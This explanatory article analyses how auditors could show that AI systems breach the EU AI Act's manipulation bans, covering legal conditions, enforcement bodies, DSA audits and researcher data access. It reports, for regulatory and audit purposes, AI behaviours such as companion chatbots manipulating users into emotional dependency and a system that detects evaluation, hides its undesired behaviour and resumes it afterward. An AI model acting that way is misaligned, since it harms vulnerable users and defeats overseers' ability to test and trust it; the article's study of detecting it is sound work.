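# Auditing AI systems for prohibited manipulative effects on users

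## What the bans forbid and what has to be proved

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Some systems face no duties, some must meet transparency rules, and "high-risk" systems must meet a longer set of requirements. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices outright, and the first two prohibitions are the manipulation bans. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans apply only where significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow. They took effect on 2 February 2025 and bind providers, which put AI systems on the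 market, and deployers, which use them professionally.

An outsider has two ways to check whether a system complies with the bans. A compliance audit checks whether documented policies and controls exist and work as described. A behavioural audit feeds inputs to the running system and measures its outputs. The inputs often come from a simulated user, often called a sock puppet by researchers, which is an automated or scripted account or persona that the auditor controls.

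Two examples in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) show how hard it can be to tell a prohibited system from a permitted one. Both are companion apps, chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. The first imitates human speech and emotion and uses emotional cues to influence what its users feel and think. They become emotionally dependent on it, their use starts to resemble an addiction, and some may harm themselves or others. The Commission gives this as an example of the psychological harm that matters under Article 5(1)(a). The second app also has a human manner, responds to emotion and keeps its users more engaged as a result, but the Commission places it outside the bans because it does not otherwise manipulate or deceive people in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

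An auditor who spent an hour with each app might see no difference between them. What would the auditor have to show to say that an app is prohibited?

### Four conditions and a causal link

The European Commission divides Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
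3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to do so.

Article 5(1)(b) has the same structure, with two differences. It requires exploitation of a vulnerability instead of the technique, and it does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. According to the Commission, the second difference exists because children and other vulnerable people already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions.

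There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique (or the exploitation) to the changed behaviour, and from the changed behaviour to the harm. An auditor might find that a companion app pleads with users not to leave, and separately that many of its heavy users are depressed. The pleading may not have caused the depression, since depressed people may be more likely to seek out a companion app. The Commission also excludes harm that results from outside factors the provider could neither foresee nor control, such as a change in the user's personal life.

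All of this is the Commission's reading of Article 5. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means. The guidelines are still the most detailed account available, and national authorities are likely to start from them.

### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The classic cases are stimuli too brief or too faint to notice, such as an image flashed for an instant during a video or a spoken message hidden under louder sound. The European Commission uses the term much more broadly. Its examples include misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that the user misses another, and altering users' sense of time in a way that makes them impatient or dependent.

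This breadth addresses a criticism of the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of some vulnerable groups but not manipulation or deception in general. Critics objected that the word "subliminal" was too narrow to cover most of what AI systems might do. In 2023, Juan Pablo Bermúdez and colleagues proposed keeping the word but defining it broadly, so that a technique can be subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and beliefs. In 2024, Huixin Zhong and colleagues criticised Article 5 for using ambiguous terms and not specifying which techniques it covered.

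The final text addressed the narrowness by adding purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques to subliminal ones, but it left the ambiguity because it defines none of the three terms. The guidelines define them, and their wording on subliminal techniques is very close to the broad definition that Bermúdez and colleagues proposed. That wording may now be too broad to separate many prohibited systems from permitted ones by itself. Few people know how a recommender system, the software that selects and orders the content each user sees, makes its choices, so on a literal reading nearly every user is unaware of how the influence works. Whether a system is prohibited would then depend mostly on the conditions on distortion and harm.

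Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. The person may be fully aware of the attempt and still unable to resist it. Examples from the European Commission include background sounds or images that raise anxiety, and highly persuasive messages that a system tailors to someone's personal data.

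Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information that deceives people and influences what they do. An example is a chatbot that clones a relative's voice to run a scam. Ordinary chatbot errors mostly fall outside the ban. A system that "hallucinates", or produces false statements nobody intended, may also fall outside it if the provider has told users about this limitation and built in suitable safeguards, and if the system is not offered or used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

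One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends the undesired behaviour, and resumes it when the evaluation ends. An auditor can conclude very little from such a system's clean test result. The Commission adds that switching its behaviour in this way may itself violate the ban if significant harm is reasonably likely.

### Objective or effect

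A technique can satisfy the third condition through its objective or its effect, so a provider's good intentions are no defence. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle. The chatbot instead exploits certain users' weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as intense exercise without rest or water, which could lead to a heart attack. The ban applies even though the provider did not intend this harm, because the chatbot was capable of causing it and the provider had not taken appropriate measures to prevent it.

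No human has to have designed the manipulation, either. A system may learn it from training data with many examples of it. It may also learn it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. If people give a manipulative answer a good rating, the training rewards manipulation.

This is slightly at odds with the word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a). The Commission resolves this by looking for the purpose in the technique and the system's behaviour rather than in the provider's state of mind. It makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It gives no rule for how often a behaviour must recur before it stops being incidental. A court might draw the line quite differently and give "purposefully" more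 weight than the Commission does.

The exception makes the frequency of manipulative replies important to an auditor. One manipulative reply in ten thousand conversations looks like an accident, but a plea to stay that appears nearly every time a user says goodbye does not, even if nobody at the company asked for it.

The distinction between objective and effect also affects which audit to choose. The law has a separate term, "intended purpose", for the use a provider specifies for its system. The Commission expects that a manipulative objective will seldom appear in the instructions, sales material or technical documentation, so a compliance audit limited to these documents would probably miss it. Documents do help in assessing safeguards, since they can show which risks the provider foresaw, which tests it ran and what it did about the results.

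### How much distortion, and in whom

Article 5(1)(a) refers to a decision that people would not otherwise have taken. Read strictly, this requires a comparison that nobody can make for a single person, because the same person cannot be both exposed and not exposed to the technique. The European Commission eases the problem by borrowing from EU consumer law, particularly the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under that directive, an authority need not prove that a misleading practice changed what consumers did, only that it was capable of doing so.

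The manipulation bans also require only sufficient indication that the effects on behaviour are likely to materialise, or that the system is capable of producing them. The effects need not have fully materialised. The assessment must consider all the circumstances of the case, existing scientific knowledge and methods, and any available information about the system's influence on people in real life. An auditor therefore does not need to find a person whose decision the system changed, although finding one would strengthen the case.

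The word "capable" relaxes the requirement to prove that a distortion has happened, but the distortion that the auditor shows to be possible must still be substantial, with a clearly reduced ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. An experiment with enough participants might show beyond reasonable doubt that a chatbot moves two people in a hundred from one brand of toothpaste to another, and a lawyer could still call the influence minor.

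The Commission also says that to make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their own behaviour. An auditor can ask users about each of these. For example, users who know that a companion app's affection is a product feature that lengthens sessions are better informed than users who don't, even if both groups stay up equally late talking to it.

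Consumer law judges a practice by its effect on the decisions of the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This consumer is a legal construct, so nobody has to prove that a given percentage of real consumers would fall for the practice. Judges and authorities use their own judgement, helped by behavioural research, to determine the typical reaction. In Compass Banca (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions.

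When a system affects a group, the reference point under the AI Act is the average individual in the group it targets. For an app aimed at teenagers, this would be an average teenager, who may respond differently from an average adult. The Commission allows authorities to look at a specific individual instead when the average is difficult or ineffective to assess. Its examples are manipulation closely tailored to one person and harmful effects on specific vulnerable groups. Companion apps seem a natural case, since an app that adapts to each user over several months may have no typical conversation to start from. The evidence then has to come from records of what the app told that person, or from simulated users that closely resemble them.

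### When harm is significant

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the AI Act does not define how much of it is "significant". The European Commission leaves this to a case-by-case assessment. The factors it lists include the severity of the harm, including how different harms combine, and the context, including a person's existing condition and the cumulative effect of many small actions. Scale and intensity also matter, so harm to many people weighs more, as does the vulnerability of those affected, because harm that is tolerable for adults may be unacceptable for children. Long-lasting or irreversible harm will typically be significant, while brief and reversible effects may not be unless they occur frequently.

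Suicide, serious injury and the loss of someone's savings are clearly significant harms, while bruises and passing discomfort ordinarily are not. The difficult cases involve psychological harm, which the Commission describes as harder to measure because it may build up over time without being apparent at first. Dependence on a companion app is this kind of harm. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes an app that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them, and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, so an auditor who scores messages one at a time could pass every one of them and miss the harm they may do together over weeks or months.

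As with distortion, the harm has to be reasonably likely but need not have occurred yet. The Commission gives particular weight to whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and whether they took appropriate steps to avoid it. Two apps that converse with users in the same way might therefore be judged differently if one company monitors its users for signs of crisis and the other does nothing. A system's opacity can also affect the conclusion about causation, though the Commission does not explain whether it makes causation easier or harder to establish.

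### The limits of the ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) covers only vulnerability due to age (children under 18 and older people), disability, or a specific social or economic situation. This last category includes people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. It may also include people in temporary situations such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration. The European Commission excludes grievances and loneliness, on the grounds that anyone may experience them.

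This is a large exclusion for companion apps, since lonely adults are an obvious audience. An auditor who finds that an app exploits the loneliness of a healthy 35-year-old has to bring the case under Article 5(1)(a) and show both a prohibited technique and an appreciable impairment of informed decision-making. If the user is 15, the auditor can use Article 5(1)(b), which requires neither. Where the two bans seem to overlap, the Commission would apply the one that fits the dominant aspect of the practice. That is (a) if the practice works on people regardless of any specific vulnerability, and (b) if it targets one of the protected groups.

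Unequal results alone are not exploitation. An AI system may disadvantage poorer people because of biased training data, even though nobody targeted them, and the Commission would not automatically treat this as a breach. It does consider it exploitation to use low-income postcodes to target people in desperate financial straits with advertisements for predatory financial products. Targeting by loosely related traits, such as someone's phone model or how often they travel, falls outside the ban.

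However, a provider or deployer does count as exploiting people in such a situation if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is reasonably likely, and fails to take appropriate corrective measures. An audit report can therefore change the legal position of the company that receives it, because the company then knows about a bias that had been inadvertent.

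### Persuasion, and how narrowly to read the bans

Advertisers, doctors and teachers try to change what people do, and the manipulation bans do not forbid most of this. The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate in its information and respectful of a person's ability to choose. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. A service that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to support them better, counts as persuasion, while a system that secretly infers emotions to offer a higher price when a person is most likely to accept it counts as manipulation.

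Consent can make an otherwise prohibited technique acceptable. Even subliminal cues are acceptable in a language-learning program if users know about them and have freely agreed. Complying with data protection and consumer law also makes a practice more likely to be lawful, but does not guarantee it. Advertising and other common commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves.

Some of these criteria are much easier to audit than others. An auditor can check whether an app discloses its use of emotion recognition by reading its screens and testing its functions. It is harder to judge whether the app's interests align with those of its users, because the criterion is vaguer and most commercial software would meet it only in part. A system can also fail the persuasion test, and even plainly manipulate people, without falling under the bans. If significant harm is not reasonably likely,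 the case falls under consumer law or some other field.

In its guidelines, the Commission states that Article 5 should be interpreted narrowly, because its prohibitions interfere most with the freedom of others and carry the highest fines. But it also calls for a comprehensive approach to harm, including indirect effects, and for precaution where vulnerable groups face uncertain but potentially significant harm. These principles conflict in doubtful cases. Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is to read the conditions strictly but resolve doubts about the evidence in favour of children and other protected groups. Either way, auditors should expect a company's lawyers to quote the passage on narrow interpretation.

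### Fines, amendments and enforcement so far

A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans took effect in February 2025, but nobody could impose a fine at first because the rules on enforcement did not apply until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives that date as the start of enforcement by EU and national bodies.

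No fine under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) appears to be public as of early December 2026, so there is no decided case to show how much evidence is enough. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Act's first test came from incidents at AI laboratories, which is a separate issue from manipulating users. Other laws may supply some guidance because data protection authorities have already acted against some of the practices that Article 5 prohibits, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes.

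The EU amended Article 5 in the summer of 2026 but left the manipulation bans as they were. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds two new bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives their start date as 2 December 2026. When a system is not intended to generate such material, its provider still breaches the new bans if the system's design makes that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and reasonable safeguards are missing. An auditor can test for this by trying to reproduce the output. Reproducing an output is not enough to show a breach of the manipulation bans, because they apply only when something has happened, or is likely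 to happen, in a person's life.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is its first yearly review of the list of banned practices. Most of the member states the Commission consulted saw no need to amend the list, and they noted that there was little practical experience with the bans. The Commission concluded that the bans already cover the most harmful cases of addictive design and may cover AI companions that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and it promised to monitor both.

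The proposed EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026 contains a more direct rule for minors. As Roeingh explains, it would require providers of companion apps and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". If it passes in this form, an auditor of a children's app could stop after showing that dependency is likely, without proving significant harm. It would still be hard to distinguish dependency from attachment.

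### Comparable rules in the United States

Few comparable rules exist outside the EU. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that very few countries had put forward legislation on AI companions. In the United States, the nearest general rule is the long-standing federal ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no countervailing benefit outweighs. Deception needs no proof of injury, only a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. California's companion chatbot law, as enacted in October 2025, instead prescribes conduct. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person might think otherwise, keep a protocol for conversations about suicide, and regularly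 remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An auditor can check much of this with a simulated user in an afternoon, but an app could follow all these rules and still make its users dependent.

### The conditions as audit questions

The European bans require more to be proved, and no single test will cover all of it. The table below restates each legal condition as a question that an auditor can investigate.

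| Legal condition | Applies to | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market, putting into service or use | (a) and (b) | Which version of the system do people in the EU meet, and who are its provider and deployer? |
| Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | (a) | What does the system do to influence people, how often does it do so, and can users notice and resist it? |
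| Exploitation of vulnerability | (b) | Does the system make use of weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, or does its provider knowingly let it do so? |
| Objective or effect of material distortion | (a) and (b) | Does the design or behaviour of the system aim at a substantial change in what people do, or is the system capable of causing one in an average member of the targeted group? |
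| Appreciable impairment of an informed decision | (a) | Do users understand their options, the risks, and the system's influence on them? |
| Significant harm | (a) and (b) | What damage follows or is reasonably likely to follow, to whom, how severe is it, and how long does it last? |
| Causal link | (a) and (b) | Does the evidence connect the system's conduct to the changed behaviour and the behaviour to the harm, or could something else explain them? |
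| Foreseeability and safeguards | (a) and (b) | Could the provider or deployer have foreseen the harm, and do its preventive measures work? |

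## Who may audit a deployed system, and what official audits have checked

Anyone can open an account on a companion app and record its replies, but far fewer people can see the company's logs, its experiment results or the instructions its engineers gave the chatbot. Some of the legal conditions are hard to test without this access, which depends on who the auditor is and which law applies to the service.

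The EU's AI Act contains the manipulation bans but does not require independent audits of compliance with them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, requires the largest services to commission an independent audit every year. These audits check compliance with the DSA's own duties, not with the AI Act's manipulation bans.

### Who enforces the manipulation bans

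Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that member states put in charge of AI systems, enforce the AI Act by default. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act may complain, including researchers and consumer groups who have suffered no harm themselves.

The Digital Omnibus on AI created a large exception. It made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on, and for AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform. A very large platform is an online platform or search engine with over 45 million monthly EU users that the Commission has designated for the DSA's strictest duties. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*,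 the change took effect on 2 August 2026.

The AI Office supervises ChatGPT, for example, because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. It also supervises Instagram's recommender system, because Instagram is a very large platform. But if a start-up builds a companion app on a model licensed from OpenAI, a national authority supervises the app. A national authority also supervises a talking toy, even if the toy's maker trained the model, because the Omnibus leaves AI in toys and many other regulated products to national authorities. The AI Office is responsible for deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. If a gym used ChatGPT to talk members out of cancelling, the gym would therefore answer to a national authority, while OpenAI would answer to the AI Office for the same conversations.

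Authorities in 27 countries are thus responsible for many small companion apps, and some of these authorities were set up late. The European Parliament and Council gave these delays as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems in July 2026.

The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or by a binding decision. It can inspect offices, copy records, and question staff. It can also order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works, and keep data and documents. Orders to keep records could matter a great deal because a chatbot can change from one week to the next. If a user complains in March about conversations from January, investigators need the January logs and instructions. A company that defies a binding decision risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

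The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, a general product law that the AI Act builds on, lets authorities obtain a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it to gather evidence. This suits behavioural audits well, as it presumably allows an inspector to sign up for a chatbot as a lonely 15-year-old and observe how it responds.

The AI Office may also appoint outside auditors to help it, but the AI Act does not require companies to commission audits of their compliance with the manipulation bans. The Act does require an outside body to assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale, but that assessment covers the requirements for high-risk systems, not the bans. This makes some sense, because a certification body cannot certify an illegal product. Still, a company can run a companion app for years without an independent check of whether it manipulates its users.

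An authority that investigates may find little documentation. The Act's detailed documentation duties apply to high-risk systems, which most companion apps probably are not, and those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a system the AI Office supervises can ask the AI Office to look into it. The request must name the company, describe the facts and give well-founded reasons for suspicion, including any negative effects. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. An outside audit could supply most of what the request needs, but the AI Office may still decline to open a case.

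### Powers over models and powers over systems

The AI Office has separate powers over general-purpose AI models, which it has also been able to use since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The maximum fine for breaching the manipulation bans is more than twice as high.

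The two sets of powers are easy to confuse because the same office now holds both and often deals with the same companies. A model is the trained network. An AI system is the product people use, which may add a persona, a memory of past conversations, an interface and a schedule of notifications. The manipulation bans apply to systems. One model can power both a tax assistant and a companion app that sends messages pleading with users to stay. Evaluating the model can show at most that it is capable of producing such messages, so the auditor still has to test the app.

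The AI Office sent its first requests for information under its powers over AI models after the incidents at AI laboratories. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. None of these topics is manipulation, although monitoring could turn up evidence of it.

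### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA opens companies to much more outside scrutiny than the AI Act does, but its strictest duties bind only very large platforms, of which there were 28 after the latest designations in August 2026. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Under Article 37, they must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet these and other DSA duties. Article 39 requires them to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, and Article 40 gives authorities and researchers access to their data.

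The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, puts total fines so far at about 870 million euros, from decisions against AliExpress, Temu and X. The process is slow. Temu, an online marketplace, was designated in May 2024 and fined two years later, in May 2026 (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

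A DSA audit could help enforce the manipulation bans, but only indirectly. A platform might conclude in its risk assessment that endless recommendations harm some teenagers' sleep and mood. An auditor could confirm that the platform had assessed this risk and taken steps to reduce it. Neither the platform nor the auditor would need to identify a manipulative technique, show that it distorted anyone's decision, or judge whether the harm was significant.

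The Digital Omnibus nevertheless makes these documents important. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe a platform's DSA risk assessment, its measures to reduce risk and its audit as the "first point of entry" for assessing its AI systems under the AI Act. They add that the AI Office may still investigate on its own, and that authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If confidential data in a DSA case showed that a recommender system keeps depressed teenagers awake, the AI Office would probably have to request the data again under the AI Act, though it could still read the published audit report.

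### What researchers can request, and the decision against X

Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access. Under Article 40(12), they can collect publicly accessible data from a very large platform, such as public posts and how many people liked them. This access is open to researchers outside universities, including those at non-profit organisations. Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can request data that are not public. A national authority vets applicants by checking that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and need them to study systemic risks or the platform's measures against those risks.

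The European Commission set out the procedure for Article 40(4) in a delegated act, a more detailed set of rules under the DSA, which took effect on 29 October 2025. The act lists examples of data researchers may request, including the content individual users saw and how they engaged with it, the data behind personalised recommendations, and data on ad targeting. Researchers may also request the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. These results could be very useful evidence of whether a feature changes behaviour. The platform can ask the authority to amend a request if it does not have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Platforms will probably often object on these grounds when researchers request the results of experiments.

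Few requests seem to have got far at first. Germany's national authority had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land. The rules had been in effect for only two months, which is very early to judge them, and the figures do not show why the applicants withdrew. Some researchers have since used the right, including the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which is studying through vetted access whether the AI-written summaries in Google Search draw readers away from news sites.

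Access to public data led to the first fine under the DSA. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social media platform, 120 million euros for three breaches:

- X's blue checkmark was a deceptive design. Users could take it as a sign that X had verified an account's owner, although anyone could buy one. Regulators said this exposed users to scams and manipulation.
- X's archive of advertisements fell short of the disclosure rules in Article 39.
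- X obstructed researchers' access to public data, in breach of Article 40(12). As eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* explains, its terms of service forbade independent collection of public information, for example by scraping (automated copying from web pages), and its official access procedure created further hurdles.

The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would deal with the checkmark and 90 working days to fix the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

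The third breach matters most to behavioural auditors, many of whom rely on automated collection. The decision suggests that a very large platform cannot ban all such collection in its terms of service. It is less clear whether this protects auditors who run simulated users, since these are fake accounts and may see recommendations that are not public. The decision does not help auditors of smaller companion apps, which the DSA's research rights do not cover. The first breach shows that deceptive design can be much easier to prove under the DSA than under the AI Act, because the Commission did not have to prove that the checkmark had significantly harmed anyone.

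X, its parent company and Musk each challenged the decision in court on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In September, the US Justice Department applied to support X before the EU's General Court, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. No judgment appears to be public as of early December 2026.

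### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest duties. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, above the threshold of 45 million. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts and can search the web to do so. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The first DSA audit reports on other platforms appeared a little over a year after those platforms' duties began, so the first one on ChatGPT might become public in early 2028.

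It is unclear whether audits of ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) will cover ordinary conversations or only web searches. This matters for the manipulation bans because a user who tells ChatGPT that nobody else understands them is probably not searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the designation decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. But Article 34 also covers risks from systems related to the designated service, and they argue that the chat function could count as one. Even if it does not, they think the risk assessment should examine how OpenAI designs and uses its model, because this affects the information that search users receive.

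The argument about related systems seems plausible. The same model writes the answer whether or not it has searched the web, and a single conversation can switch between answers with and without search several times. The Commission also says it will gain powers to investigate "any related system". But a narrow reading remains possible, and OpenAI would have an obvious interest in it.

On the broad reading, an auditor would check whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risks ChatGPT poses to minors and to users' mental well-being, and whether its safeguards worked. On the narrow reading, the auditor would focus on how ChatGPT finds, ranks and cites sources. Advertising would fall under either reading. OpenAI began showing ads to some European users in August 2026 and, according to PPC Land, chose them at first by conversation topic, the user's general location and device type. It will have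 to keep a public archive of these ads. The archive would show who paid for an ad and whom it targeted, but probably not the conversation in which it appeared. If someone mentions their debts to ChatGPT and then sees an ad for an expensive loan, the auditor would need the conversation as well.

ChatGPT will also have to offer a recommendation option without profiling, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). This duty was written for feeds of posts and videos, and an auditor will have to decide what it means for a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. For example, if ChatGPT suggests a holiday in Portugal because the user once mentioned a fear of flying, the auditor will have to decide whether that recommendation is based on profiling.

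### Five levels of access

An auditor might use these legal routes to obtain five main kinds of material. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to get.

| Level of access | Who can usually get it | Condition it helps most to test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Anyone, though terms of service often forbid automated accounts | Technique: what the system does and how often | Whether real users get the same treatment and act differently because of it |
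| User data | Anyone who can recruit willing users | Exploitation of vulnerability, and harm that builds up over months | What happened to people who did not take part |
| Platform data | Authorities, the platform's own auditors and, for very large platforms, vetted researchers | Scale of the harm and which groups suffer it | Whether the system caused the patterns in the data |
| Internal experiments | The same people, if they know which experiments to ask for | Material distortion, the causal link and foreseeability | Slow effects, and outcomes the company did not measure |
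| Model and code | Authorities, and auditors whom the company lets in | Objective: what the system aims to achieve | How people respond |

User data often come from data donation, in which users give auditors records of the output they received from a system. Auditors can check these records against the results of tests run through the public interface. If a chatbot pleads with real users but not with simulated ones, the auditor has reason to suspect that it detects tests.

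The hardest material to get is not always the most useful. Code might show that a companion app picks whichever notification is most likely to bring a user back. This would be strong evidence of the app's objective but would not show that anyone lost sleep, money or friends. Internal experiments are probably the most valuable for proving distortion, because the company has already compared people who were exposed to the technique with people who were not. They can also show that the company knew about a harmful effect, which is relevant to whether the harm was foreseeable. But companies mostly measure what interests them, such as time spent in the app, and a two-week test would miss a dependency that took six months to form.

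None of the five levels directly shows whether users could make an informed decision, so the auditor still has to ask them.

### How EY and KPMG checked the same duties

Auditors with a DSA mandate can get much more of this material than most outsiders. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how auditors used it in four reports from the first wave of DSA audits, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The reports cover August 2023 to June 2024, and the analysis drew on about 180 pages of them. Solarova and colleagues compared how the auditors checked three duties that depend on the behaviour of algorithms, noting the methods, evidence, acknowledged limits and conclusion for each platform.

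The first duty is to give users control over recommender systems, including an option that does not rely on profiling. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced them, but did not report by how much. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and that users could easily find and change it. A setting could pass this test without changing any recommendations. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms differ.

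KPMG reported that it could not establish whether TikTok's settings had worked properly throughout the audit period, because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence" on all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems.

Under the second duty, platforms must not show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted a definition under which reasonable certainty meant the age that users had stated. A 13-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old would count as an adult, and the audit would not detect the mistake. Meta, which owns both platforms, had stopped showing any ads to users it identified as minors, but this does not protect minors it identified as adults. At YouTube, EY stated that it had validated the sorting of users into minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but it published neither its method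 nor an error rate. For TikTok, KPMG issued a disclaimer of opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, declining to reach a conclusion. It cited the European Commission's open proceedings against TikTok, so the audit did not examine how well TikTok could tell users' ages.

The third duty is not to target ads by profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, sexual orientation or political opinions. For YouTube, EY relied on advertisers being able to choose only from permitted criteria, none of which used such data. For Facebook and Instagram, it noted that contracts made someone other than the platforms responsible for the data used in ad campaigns. KPMG tested whether TikTok automatically blocked ads with forbidden keywords. None of these checks could rule out that a permitted criterion served as a proxy for a forbidden one. An advertiser who cannot select people with depression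 might still reach many of them by targeting people interested in sleep aids and self-help videos. The same weakness would affect an audit of whether ads exploit people in financial distress.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, had admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other platforms received positive ones even though their auditors had faced similar difficulties and sometimes published no support for their claims. If this pattern is general, it gives auditors a reason to look less closely, since they will rarely lack evidence if they check only that a button exists.

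Four reports are too few to show that the pattern is general. All the limits that auditors admitted come from one report, KPMG's on TikTok, so KPMG may have been stricter, or TikTok may have kept worse records. The contrast between the firms is still hard to dismiss, because they were checking the same legal duties. At a minimum, a positive conclusion about one platform and a negative one about another do not show that the first complies better. The study also covers only the first wave of audits. Platforms have had to commission new ones every year since, and Solarova and colleagues accept that these may use better methods.

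### The case for the auditors, and who pays them

The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial statements. It allows them to inspect documents and code, watch staff carry out a process, question managers, seek confirmation from third parties, and repeat a procedure. Under this standard, KPMG was right not to give a positive conclusion without enough evidence. The rules on DSA audits require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence, but they give little guidance on how much is sufficient, so auditors must rely on professional judgement.

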